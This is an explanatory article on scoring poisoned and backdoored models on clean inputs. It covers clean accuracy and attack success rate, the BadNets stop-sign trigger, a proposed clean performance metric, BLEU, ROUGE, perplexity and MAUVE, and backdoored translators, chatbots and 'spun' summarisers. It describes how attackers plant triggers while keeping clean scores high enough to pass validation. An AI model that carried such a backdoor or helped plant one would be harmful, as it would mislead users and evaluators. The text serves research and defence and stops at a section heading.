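# How to measure a poisoned model's performance on clean inputs when accuracy does not fit

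## What is a poisoned model, and what was clean accuracy meant to show?

Poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model during its training. The attacker tampers with the training examples or the training procedure so that the finished model shows some behaviour the attacker chose. Most people who use a model take data sets from the internet, pay another company to run the training, or start from a model that a stranger has published, and each of these gives someone else a chance to poison the model.

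Researchers who study poisoned models usually report how reliably the bad behaviour appears when the attacker wants it, and how well the model does its ordinary job the rest of the time. For a classifier, which sorts inputs into fixed categories, the usual measure of the ordinary job is clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs that the model labels correctly. Tasks such as writing, drawing or acting seldom have one right answer, so researchers need another measure for models that do them. The choice depends on what clean accuracy was meant to show, which is easiest to see with a classifier.

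### Poisoned data, poisoned models, backdoors

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 papers in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* and distinguished two kinds of poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker alters only the training data, and the victim trains a model on it using their own procedure. In model poisoning, the attacker runs the training, may also alter the data, and hands over a finished model. This attacker can check the model's clean accuracy before handing it over and retrain if the score is poor. An attacker who supplies only data has to guess how the victim's training will turn out, though many papers on data poisoning assume that the attacker knows the procedure.

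Either route can leave a backdoor in the model, meaning poisoned behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger is the part of the input that switches the behaviour on, such as a word, a pattern of pixels or a topic. The payload is the behaviour, such as a wrong label, an insult or a harmful command. A clean input is one without the trigger. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, lists backdoor poisoning as an attack on a system's integrity, not its availability. This fits, because a model with a backdoor still works for nearly everyone nearly all of the time.

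### The stop sign with a sticker

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced backdoors to deep learning with a scenario about outsourcing. A user who lacks the computing power to train a neural network sends the design and training data to a company the user does not fully trust. The user keeps back some labelled examples as a validation set and accepts the returned network only if its accuracy on them reaches a target, $a^*$. The target might come from the user's knowledge of the field, a simpler model trained in-house, or a contract. The attacker has to plant a backdoor in a network that still passes this test, without ever seeing the validation set.

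Gu and colleagues' best-known example is a network that finds and classifies traffic signs in photographs taken from a car. The data set held 8,612 images of US signs, classed as stop, speed limit or warning. They pasted a picture about the size of a Post-it note onto the lower part of some stop signs in the training images, labelled those signs "speed limit", and trained the network on the altered and unaltered images together. They made one poisoned network with a yellow square as the trigger, one with a bomb and one with a flower.

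| Network | Accuracy on clean signs (%) | Stop signs with the sticker labelled "speed limit" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest training | 90.0 | not measured |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 93.7 |

The bomb trigger lowered clean accuracy by almost three points, and the flower trigger did not lower it. The team also stuck a yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed the sign, which the poisoned network labelled a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The sticker alone does not explain such errors, because in a companion experiment the yellow square lowered the honestly trained network's accuracy only from 90.0% to 82.0%.

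Poisoning attacks existed before BadNets. Gu and colleagues cite one by Shen and others in which poisoning 10% of the training data made a network misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time. They argue that any validation set would have exposed that network, so nobody would have used it. BadNets was new because the poisoned network passed the user's own validation check.

### Two numbers from one test set

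The clean accuracy of a classifier $f$ on $N$ clean test inputs $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$ is

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the model's label is the correct one and 0 if not. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. If $T$ is the operation that adds the trigger, $y_t$ the label the attacker wants, and $M$ the number of inputs used,

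$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[f(T(x_j))=y_t].$$

This pair is still the standard. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, report both for every classifier they retrain.

An invented test set contains 200 photographs: 80 stop signs, 70 speed-limit signs and 50 warning signs. A poisoned network labels 75, 64 and 47 of them correctly, respectively, for a total of 186 and a clean accuracy of 93%. A network trained the same way but without the poison labels 188 correctly, or 94%. If the poisoned network labels 72 of the 80 stop signs as speed-limit signs once they carry the sticker, its attack success rate is 72/80, or 90%.

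The result of the second formula depends on which inputs the tester counts. If a tester put stickers on all 200 signs and counted every answer of "speed limit", a harmless network that ignores the sticker and recognises 64 of the 70 real speed-limit signs would score 32%. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, therefore leave out inputs of the target class. Dey and Islam count only the class that the attacker wants to disguise, but even a clean network can then score above zero. They trained networks on correctly labelled images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them on images with the trigger added. The networks mistook 0.1% of the trucks for deer and 6.1% of the dogs for cats, so an attack with a 6% success rate at turning dogs into cats would have had no effect.

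A payload can be something other than a label. For a model that writes summaries, Fendley and colleagues let each output's success score fall anywhere between 0 and 1, for instance according to how toxic the output is.

### Who needs clean accuracy, and for what

An attacker needs a poisoned model to be accurate enough on clean inputs that users will adopt it. *Claim-Guided Textual Backdoor Attack for Practical Applications* (2024) describes rival attacks that greatly reduce clean accuracy as cases of "model adoption failure". An attacker will often have to give up some clean accuracy to get a stronger backdoor. Gu and colleagues measured this tradeoff for a user who downloads a poisoned US traffic-sign network and retrains its last layers on Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly above the 72.7% of a network that had not been poisoned, and 61.6%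 on signs with the trigger. A twentyfold amplification of the neurons that respond to the trigger reduced accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1%, but also reduced clean accuracy to 68.3%. A hundredfold amplification reduced them to 30.8% and 59.4%. How much clean accuracy an attacker can give up depends on the minimum the user will accept, $a^*$.

Defenders use clean accuracy to measure how much a defence harms the model, since most ways of removing a backdoor do some damage by pruning the model, retraining it or discarding training data. Guo and colleagues require any defence to achieve "harmless removal", meaning that the repaired model scores about as well on clean inputs as before and has an attack success rate near zero. The tolerable loss is a matter of choice, and few papers have stated their limit. *Pick your Poison* (2023) sets it at two percentage points, so a defence has to stop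 if it takes a classifier from 95% clean accuracy to below 93%. To its authors' knowledge, no other paper on backdoor defences had named a limit.

Dey and Islam studied an attack that flips 3% of the training labels and alters no images. The poisoned network had 89.5% clean accuracy, against 92.6% for one trained on correct labels, and the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time. They then ran SPECTRE, a published defence that deletes suspicious training examples. It removed a fifth of the examples in every class, and retraining on the rest raised clean accuracy to 90.9% and cut attack success to about 1%. Another filter deleted only 6% of the data and did better on both measures, at least for this pair of classes (trucks disguised as deer). On three harder pairs, the attack still succeeded about a quarter of the time after filtering.

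The researcher uses clean accuracy differently, to show that the poison is selective. Attack success rate alone cannot show this. A broken network that answers "speed limit" to everything has an attack success rate of 100%, but its clean accuracy on the invented test set is 70/200, or 35%, so it would not be considered backdoored. Guo and colleagues define a successful attack by two conditions, a high attack success rate and a clean accuracy close to that of an unpoisoned model. The second condition is a comparison, so a clean accuracy of 93% means little without the unpoisoned network's score of 94%.

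### Other names for the same quantity

Papers use several names for clean accuracy. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) calls it clean data accuracy (CDA), as does *Pick your Poison*. Another survey, *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), calls it benign accuracy (BA). Papers on text classifiers tend to use CACC. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023), the source of the label-flipping attack, uses clean test accuracy (CTA) alongside "poison test accuracy" (PTA), which is the attack success rate despite its similar name. Dey and Islam also use CTA and PTA. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) uses "clean accuracy".

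The names are not always interchangeable. In Li and colleagues' survey, "benign accuracy" refers to the poisoned model's score. *CatBack* (2025), an attack on classifiers of tabular data, uses "clean data accuracy" for that score and "benign accuracy" for the score of the clean model it is compared with. A column headed BA can therefore describe either model, so the reader has to check the paper's definitions.

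Some papers report only the difference in accuracy. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023), a large comparison of image triggers, reports a clean accuracy drop (CAD), where lower is better. *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025) defines the drop as the clean model's accuracy minus the poisoned model's. By this definition, the BadNets network with the flower trigger has a drop of −0.2 points, because it was slightly more accurate than the clean model.

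### Two meanings of "stealthiness"

Many papers justify reporting clean accuracy by saying that it measures how stealthy an attack is. Many also call an attack stealthy when its poisoned training examples are hard to spot. These are separate properties, because we can measure clean accuracy by testing the model alone and judge whether training examples look odd by inspecting the data alone.

The graph-network paper calls an attack more stealthy if clean accuracy drops less, and also if the attacker poisons a smaller share of the training set. Li and colleagues use "stealthy" only for small numbers of poisoned images that barely differ from the originals. Guo and colleagues use "stealthiness at test time" for clean accuracy and "poisoned data indistinguishability" for the training examples. In *BITE*, an attack on text classifiers, Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022) treat clean accuracy as stealth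 "at the model level" and separately grade how naturally the poisoned sentences read and how suspicious they look among clean ones.

*A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, by Cui, Yuan and colleagues, counts clean accuracy as a measure of effectiveness rather than stealthiness. It treats stealthiness as a property of the poisoned text, measured by the increase in grammar errors and in perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. In its tests on film reviews, an attack that inserts trigger words raised average perplexity by 413, while one that adds a whole sentence lowered it by 142, so by this measure the reviews with the added sentence read more smoothly than the originals.

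Either property can also occur without the other in practice. Anyone looking through the BadNets training images would soon find a stop sign with a flower on it and the label "speed limit", yet the network trained on them lost no clean accuracy. The label-flipping attack changes only the labels, so there is no trigger to find, but it lowers clean accuracy by about three points.

The property an attacker has to worry about depends on what the victim receives. Cui and colleagues distinguish attackers who release a data set, which users can scan, from attackers who release a trained model but never publish its training data. The company in BadNets is the second kind. It could doctor its images as crudely as it liked, because the user received only the network and a chance to test its accuracy.

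## Why does accuracy not carry over to models that generate?

Clean accuracy suits the traffic-sign network because the network picks from a short, fixed list of labels and each photograph has one right label, so every answer is either right or wrong. Jiang, Kadhe and colleagues (2023) wanted a similar metric for poisoned models that summarise or continue a text, but knew of no established one. In *Forcing Generative Models to Degenerate Ones*, they explained that classification has "a clear and finite label space", while a text generator's output varies even for a single input.

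### A translation, a summary and a picture

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from a fixed vocabulary, which is why *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) can treat classification and next-token prediction as the same kind of function. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible answers of 20 tokens, far too many to sort into right and wrong beforehand. Models also usually draw each token at random from the probabilities they have computed, so one model can give both a good answer and a poor one to the same prompt.

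Accuracy requires an exact match, so it can mark a good translation wrong even when billions of right answers are listed. In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) tried to list every right translation of 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, which averaged 24 words. Annotators spent two hours or more per sentence building networks of interchangeable phrases ("prime minister", "PM", "premier", "head of government"). Their combined networks held a median of 21 billion English translations for each Arabic sentence and 26 billion for each Chinese one, but still lacked some translations that other people had made independently. Turning one of these independent translations into the nearest one in the network took edits amounting to 19% of the words for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half of the edits were trivial, such as "this" for "that" or an optional "the".

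Someone writing a summary has even more freedom, because they also choose what to leave out. *References Matter* (2025) compared human summaries of the same document with one another using ROUGE-L, which scores overlap in wording from 0 to 100. The averages for three collections were 28.5, 27.5 and 24.9. These summaries were all meant as good examples, so the low scores mostly reflect how many good ways there are to summarise a text. The choice of human summary also affects which system looks best. When the researchers repeatedly drew one human summary per document at random and ranked the same systems against it, the ROUGE and BLEU rankings agreed only weakly to moderately between draws. A poisoned summariser could therefore look better or worse than its clean counterpart depending on which human summary the tester used.

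Image generators can't be scored by checking each output against a correct answer, because two models will draw different pictures for the same prompt and no stored picture is the correct one. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) instead uses a language model to write separate grading criteria for each picture, based on the picture and its prompt. The criteria have to be specific enough ("shows exactly 3 balloons") that independent graders could be expected to agree at least 75% of the time, though people would probably agree more often on whether a photo shows a stop sign. Clean accuracy only records whether a label is right, but in *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) a judge model gives each criterion 0 for a clear defect, 1 for no defect and 2 for exceptional work, or marks it as not applicable.

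### One formula for every task

Fendley and colleagues, who work at Johns Hopkins University, state in their review that clean accuracy is appropriate only for classification models. For everything else they propose a clean performance metric (CPM). The researcher picks a function, CPF, that scores the model's answer on a single clean example, and then averages it over the clean test set:

$$\text{CPM}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\text{CPF}(M_p(x),\,y).$$

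Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the clean test set, $M_p$ is the poisoned model, $x$ is an input, and $y$ is its answer in the test set.

Clean accuracy is the special case in which the function gives 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else:

$$\text{CPF}(M_p(x),y)=\mathbf{1}[M_p(x)=y].$$

With this function, the CPM is the same as clean accuracy, so the poisoned network in the invented traffic-sign example has a CPM of 0.93. For a summariser, CPF could be the ROUGE score against a human summary, on a scale from 0 to 1. Three summaries scoring 0.31, 0.22 and 0.28 give a CPM of 0.27. Jiang and colleagues' "Clean ROUGE" is a score of this kind.

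Because CPF can take any value, the formula does not need a finite list of labels or a yes-or-no check. It still needs a $y$ for every input, though, and some tasks have none. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) point out in *MAUVE* that a model continuing a story has no "correct" output to match, and that readers judge the result on coherence, creativity and fluency. A researcher could choose a CPF that ignores $y$ and rates only the text, but as written the function receives only the answer and $y$, and nobody can rate an answer's helpfulness without seeing the question. Adding the input $x$ to the function would fix this.

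### Scores that are not averages

Fendley and colleagues give perplexity, ROUGE and a shift in ideological bias as examples of what attackers have measured on clean inputs. Perplexity almost fits their formula, and the two gaps are easy to repair. To compute perplexity, a tester averages the model's surprise (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each token) and then takes the exponential. If the average surprise is 2 on one clean text and 4 on another of the same length, the perplexity of the pair is $e^3$, about 20, whereas the average of the two separate perplexities is 31. The average surprise does fit the formula, and it ranks models exactly as perplexity does because the exponential preserves order. The formula also assumes that the tester scores what the model wrote, while perplexity on a clean test text depends on the probability the model gives to text it did not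 write.

BLEU, the traditional score for translations, causes more trouble. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, simplify it to the share of a translation's words and phrases that also occur in a human translation. If sentence $i$ has $m_i$ matches out of $w_i$, there are two ways to score $n$ sentences:

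$$\text{corpus BLEU}=\frac{\sum_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad \text{mean sentence BLEU}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\frac{m_i}{w_i}.$$

Only the mean has the form of a CPM. Corpus BLEU gives long sentences more weight, and an invented pair of sentences shows what that can hide:

| Model | Matches in a 5-word sentence | Matches in a 20-word sentence | Mean sentence score | Corpus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained control | 4 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
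| Poisoned | 2 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

The poisoned model has become worse at short sentences and better at long ones, but its corpus BLEU has not changed. Full BLEU also combines scores for phrases of several lengths and penalises short output, so it is even further from a simple average.

The difference is large in real data too. Cavalin and colleagues computed both versions for 492 sets of machine translations from a 2023 evaluation campaign. Corpus BLEU averaged 0.29 and mean sentence BLEU 0.39, and the correlation between them was only 0.48. Only one of the 345 papers they inspected had averaged BLEU sentence by sentence, so nearly every published BLEU score falls outside the review's definition. They also found that the sentence average agreed better with human judgements, so the review's formula is probably the better measure.

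No such repair exists for Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the dominant score for image generators, because it compares a whole set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) describes it as "dataset-level, not sample-level". A single picture has no FID, so there are no per-picture scores to average. MAUVE, introduced by Pillutla and colleagues, also has no per-sample score, because it compares the distribution of a model's texts with that of human texts.

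Suppose a poisoned image model answers every request for a dog with the same flawless photograph of one dog. The average CLIPScore, which measures how well each picture matches its prompt, will be excellent. FID will be poor because the pictures lack the variety of real dog photographs. *CADMA* (2026) therefore treats the two kinds of score as complementary. FID is still limited for studying poisoning, because a worse FID does not show which prompts the model now handles badly.

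### A level or a difference?

Fendley and colleagues write that a poisoned model should closely replicate the original model's performance, and that clean performance metrics (CPMs) should capture how a poisoned model differs from a clean one, but their formula includes only the poisoned model. A summariser with a CPM of 0.27 might have scored the same before poisoning, or it might have scored 0.40. Clean accuracy has the same problem, but it at least has a familiar maximum of 100%, and many readers have a rough idea of what a good classifier achieves. Few have a similar sense of ROUGE or perplexity scores. Dreyer and Marcu remarked that few researchers could explain to a casual user what a BLEU score of 27.9 means.

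*A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) lists a measure with the comparison built in, the performance drop rate:

$$\text{PDR}=\left(1-\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{poisoned}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}}\right)\times 100\%,$$

where the denominator is the accuracy of a model tuned on clean data. The invented traffic-sign networks, at 93% and 94%, give a drop rate of 1.1% on clean signs. It would be natural to put any CPM in place of accuracy here, but the sign needs watching. If poisoning raises a model's perplexity from 20 to 25, the model has become worse, and the formula returns −25%, which looks like an improvement.

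### The task decides, not the model

Accuracy can measure a generative model's clean performance on multiple-choice questions, so the review's statement that accuracy is only for classification models is too strict if it refers to the kind of model. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) plants backdoors that make a chat model write negatively about a chosen subject. To measure the payload, another language model rates the negativity of each answer from 0 to 10. For clean performance, the paper reports accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Each question has a short list of answers, one of which is right, so accuracy works as it does for traffic signs.

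*You Autocomplete Me* (2020), an early study of poisoned code completion models, measured how often the model's first suggestion was right and how often one of its first five was. Poisoned versions of GPT-2 scored 66.5% to 68.4% on first suggestions and 92.6% to 92.9% on the first five, very close to the scores of models trained on clean data.

A tester can give even generated images a yes-or-no check by choosing suitable prompts. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tests image models on things a viewer can verify, such as the number of objects, and avoids matters of taste such as style. The best model it tested scored 23.9 out of 100 under strict grading.

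Conversely, accuracy can fail for a model that generates nothing. *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2023) includes a poisoned model that estimates a person's age from a photograph of their face. A guess of 41 for someone aged 42 is nearly right, and accuracy would count it as simply wrong. The paper reports accuracy for its classifiers and root-mean-square error for the age model, which came to about 7.59 on clean photographs whichever of two methods had selected the examples to poison. (Root-mean-square error is the square root of an average, so it too sits slightly outside the CPM formula.)

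Testing a model on a task with checkable answers can leave other damage undetected. A poison that made a chat model's prose repetitive, or its advice careless, might not change a single answer on MMLU. Accuracy on that test is evidence of the model's knowledge, but it is little evidence of the quality of the writing that most users want from the model.

Some researchers have instead extended accuracy to free conversation. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) reports "clean data accuracy" for chat by counting an answer as correct if GPT-3.5 judges its meaning close enough to that of a reference answer. The researchers set a threshold $\epsilon$ for how far an answer may differ. The resulting percentage has the same name as the classifier's score, but a different judge or threshold could change it for the same answers.

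### What stands in for the label

Surveys of backdoors in language models usually sort clean metrics by task. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023) pairs question answering with exact match and F1 (which gives partial credit), translation with BLEU, summarisation with ROUGE, and free-text generation with perplexity. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2024) has much the same list. Sorting the metrics by what replaces the correct label shows more clearly what each score depends on.

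| In place of the label | Typical score | Is it an average of per-example scores? |
|---|---|---|
| A reference text | ROUGE, BLEU | ROUGE usually is; corpus BLEU is not |
| A probability model | Perplexity | Only before the exponential |
| A set of real samples | FID, MAUVE | No |
| A judge | Rating from 1 to 5 | Yes, if the judge may also see the prompt |
| An executable check | Share of programs that pass their tests | Yes |

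The closest equivalent of a label for generated text is a reference text written by a human. An output gets partial credit for resembling it. Pillutla and colleagues consider this comparison suitable for translation and summarisation, where the output has a definite target, but not for open-ended writing, where several continuations are equally plausible.

A probability model can replace the label in two different ways, both called perplexity. Jiang and colleagues measure how well the poisoned model predicts clean text, so the poisoned model supplies the probabilities and writes nothing. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lets the poisoned model write freely and measures how predictable the result is to GPT-2 Large, an older model that was not poisoned.

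When a tester compares a model's outputs with a set of real samples, no individual output has a right answer, and the tester checks only whether the outputs as a group resemble the samples.

A human or machine judge can assess an answer that nobody anticipated. To test a defence, *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a language model as the judge. For each clean prompt, the judge sees one answer from the poisoned model and one from the repaired model, in random order. It is told to ignore superficial wording and length, scores each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness, relevance and fluency, and names a winner or a tie. This method compares the two models, which the CPM formula does not do, but the result depends on the judge's preferences.

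An executable check tests what an output does. If the task is to write a function that sorts a list, a tester can run the function on several lists and see whether they come out sorted. Any number of different programs could pass, so the task has no finite list of labels and no single right answer, but the tester can still report the share of clean tasks the model got right.

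## How is clean text scored with reference texts and probabilities?

BLEU, ROUGE, perplexity and MAUVE come from language research that aims to rank unpoisoned systems. Poisoning can change a model's writing in ways that hardly affect these scores.

### Counting shared words

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, proposed scoring a machine translation by the words and phrases it has in common with human translations. The tester takes every run of one, two, three and four consecutive words in the machine's output and works out what share of each length also occurs in a human translation. These shares are the precisions $p_1$ to $p_4$. A run counts only as often as the human translation contains it, so a system gains nothing by writing "bridge" ten times. BLEU is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a penalty for output that is too short:

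$$\text{BLEU}=\min\left(1,\;e^{\,1-r/c}\right)\cdot\left(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\right)^{1/4},$$

where $c$ is the length of the machine's output and $r$ the length of the human translation.

*Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in MT Research* gives an example sentence with precisions of 0.83, 0.59, 0.31 and 0.20, which have a geometric mean of 0.42. If the machine had written 900 words where the human translators wrote 1,000, the penalty would be $e^{1-1000/900}$, or 0.89, and BLEU would fall to 0.37. Most papers multiply BLEU by 100, so they would report this as 37. According to Google Cloud's *The BLEU translation quality metric*, scores of 30 to 40 mean understandable to good translations, scores of 20 to 29 mean the gist is clear but the grammar has significant errors, and scores below 10 mean the translation is almost useless.

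ROUGE scores summaries in a similar way. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced it as a family of measures that count the words, phrases and word pairs a summary shares with summaries written by people. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The "R" stands for recall, the share of the human summary that the machine's summary covers, but many papers now report an average of recall and precision.

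Suppose the human summary is "the council approved the new bridge", and a model writes "the council rejected the new bridge". Five of the six words match, so ROUGE-1 is 5/6, or 0.83, although the meaning is reversed. A second model writes "councillors voted for the planned crossing", which is correct but scores only 1/6, or 0.17, because "the" is the only matching word.

| Model's summary | Correct? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
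|---|---|---|---|---|
| the council rejected the new bridge | No | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| councillors voted for the planned crossing | Yes | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

The reversed sentence gets a BLEU score of 0 only because the two sentences have no run of four words in common. The geometric mean is zero whenever one precision is, and NLTK, a Python library for processing language, then returns 0. In a large test set, the tester pools the counts from thousands of sentences, so the four-word precision is no longer zero and a reversed verb lowers the score very little.

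### Two scores called perplexity

Perplexity, the exponential of a model's average surprise per token, needs no human summary or translation. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th of a text's $n$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right).$$

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens of a text, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Perplexities are comparable only on the same text and between models that split text into tokens in the same way.

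Studies of poisoning use perplexity in two ways that need separate names, because papers call both "PPL" and treat lower as better. Held-out perplexity measures how well the poisoned model predicts clean human text that was kept out of its training. Generative perplexity measures how well a second, unpoisoned model predicts the poisoned model's own writing.

Held-out perplexity uses no random sampling, so it gives stable scores and takes little compute. But a model that predicts human prose well can still write poorly, because its early mistakes become the context for its later words.

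Generative perplexity depends on the model's own writing, but a low score can mean that the text is either fluent or repetitive, since both are easy to predict. Suppose a ten-token sentence has a fairly high perplexity of 40 under the scoring model. If the poisoned model writes that sentence 20 times in a row, the scoring model might soon give each later token a probability of 95%. The perplexity of the whole passage is then about 1.3, far lower than that of any normal human writing. A tester who treats lower perplexity as better would rank this model above one that writes normally. A model that answers every request with the same fluent paragraph will also score well.

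A partial remedy is to measure the perplexity of human text under the same model and use that as the target. Output well below the target is as suspect as output well above it.

### MAUVE compares two collections

Pillutla and colleagues designed MAUVE for open-ended writing, and it handles repetition better. The tester collects a few thousand human texts and about as many from the model. A separate language model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar texts close together, and an algorithm sorts all the texts into clusters. The tester then calculates $P$, the share of the human texts in each cluster, and $Q$, the share of the model's texts in each.

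To compare them, the tester forms mixtures $R_\lambda=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q$ for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and measures how far $P$ and $Q$ each lie from the mixture. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,R)=\sum_k P_k\ln\frac{P_k}{R_k},$$

which is zero when the two sets of proportions agree. Each $\lambda$ gives one point, with coordinates $e^{-\text{KL}(P\|R_\lambda)}$ and $e^{-\text{KL}(Q\|R_\lambda)}$. MAUVE is the area under the curve through these points.

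Suppose there are only two clusters, news and fiction, and the human texts are split evenly between them, while a poisoned model writes only news. With $\lambda=1/2$, the mixture is three quarters news and one quarter fiction. The divergence from the mixture is 0.14 for the human texts and 0.29 for the model's, which gives the point (0.87, 0.75) on the curve. The area under the whole curve is 0.89, while a model whose proportions matched the human ones would score 1. Without scaling, two collections with no cluster in common still score 0.5, so testers usually multiply the divergences by a constant, which brings the lowest score close to 0.

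MAUVE compares collections of texts, so it doesn't matter to the score which text answered which prompt. A summariser that wrote an excellent summary of the wrong article every time could get a perfect score. The score also depends on the clusters. If they separate news from fiction but not praise from criticism, a change of tone will not affect it. None of the poisoning studies described below used MAUVE.

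### BLEU on a poisoned translator and a poisoned chatbot

Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation*, did some of the earliest work on backdoors in text-generating models. They poisoned English–German translation models to produce a fixed malicious sentence whenever a trigger appeared. They also poisoned a dialogue model, trained on film subtitles, to give abusive replies. In each case they kept all the clean training data and added 1 to 50 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones.

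They used BLEU for both halves of the evaluation. On clean inputs, it compares the output with the normal translation or reply, and on triggered inputs with the malicious one. These are the results for triggers that are short nonsense words such as "cf", with the smaller of the two translation data sets:

| Poisoned examples per 100 clean ones | Translation, clean | Translation, triggered | Dialogue, clean | Dialogue, triggered |
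|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.78 | 0 | 1.86 | 0 |
| 1 | 28.74 | 90.19 | 1.82 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 28.49 | 99.12 | 1.43 | 2.65 |
| 50 | 28.31 | 100 | 1.25 | 4.13 |

The translator lost less than 2% of its clean BLEU score, and its triggered score of 100 shows that the attack worked. The dialogue results are harder to interpret. The chatbot's clean score fell by a third, but that was only 0.61 points, slightly more than the translator's 0.47. On Google Cloud's scale, even the unpoisoned chatbot would be almost useless, but the scale is for translations. A message like "I love you so much" has many reasonable replies, so even a good chatbot will rarely pick the words in the test set. The decline is probably real, since it appeared with all four attack methods, but BLEU can't show whether the replies became worse or merely different.

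The triggered dialogue score has the same weakness. The training data contained more than 134,000 different abusive replies, so a model could insult the user every time and still match few of the reference insults. Readers therefore cannot tell from the score of 4.13 how often the attack succeeded.

BLEU did fall sharply when the damage was severe. Sun and colleagues also tested filters that look for triggers in each input and alter whatever seems suspicious. They tried ONION, an older filter that removes words that make a sentence less natural, on a translator with a backdoor triggered by sentence structure. ONION wrongly flagged 47% of clean inputs, and clean BLEU fell from 28.43 to 13.2. Their own filter wrongly flagged 4%, and clean BLEU was 28.0.

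### Summaries that change their tone

*Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) describes an attack that relies on a text having many good summaries, so the attacker can slant a summary without making it bad. A "spun" summariser works normally on most articles. When an article mentions a chosen name, it produces a summary with a slant, such as a positive one.

A spun version of BART, a summarisation model with 140 million parameters, was tested on BBC news articles. When the trigger was present, it scored 40.2 on ROUGE-1, against 41.7 for the unspun model. A sentiment classifier rated 65.3% of its summaries positive, against 41.2% of the unspun model's. From the ROUGE scores alone, the 1.5-point drop would look like a minor loss of quality.

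One of the paper's examples is a story about an escaped lion. The unspun model's summary scored 47.6 on ROUGE-1. A model spun to be insulting wrote "A lazy lion has escaped from a national park in South Africa", which scored 56.2. Nothing in the human summary supports "lazy", but that is only one of the twelve words, and the rest matched the human summary better than the unspun model's summary did.

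These examples concern triggered inputs, where the attack was meant to change the tone. In some of the experiments, the tone of clean outputs changed too, and the usual scores barely changed there either.

| Task, clean inputs | Quality score, unspun | Quality score, spun | Positive outputs, unspun | Positive outputs, spun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of BBC news (ROUGE-1) | 41.7 | 41.9 | 41.2% | 40.3% |
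| Summaries of patents (ROUGE-1) | 40.1 | 39.4 | 83.6% | 44.3% |
| News writing by GPT-2 (held-out perplexity) | 26.3 | 26.6 | 48.3% | 34.8% |

The cause is probably a term in the attack's training that pushes the model towards the opposite sentiment when the trigger is absent, to keep the spin from spreading to clean inputs. On patents, this seems to have overshot badly. The number of positive summaries fell by almost half, while ROUGE-1 fell by 0.7 points. The comparison is slightly uneven because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov ran the unspun model on inputs that contained the trigger word, but a single word is unlikely to account for a difference of 39 points.

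BLEU was more sensitive in their translation tests. A German–English model kept its score of 39.4 on clean text, but its score fell to 32.1 on text with the trigger. They attribute the drop partly to the short texts, in which one changed word can alter the meaning, and partly to a cruder method of inserting the trigger during training.

### Clean ROUGE, clean perplexity and Clean Target Match

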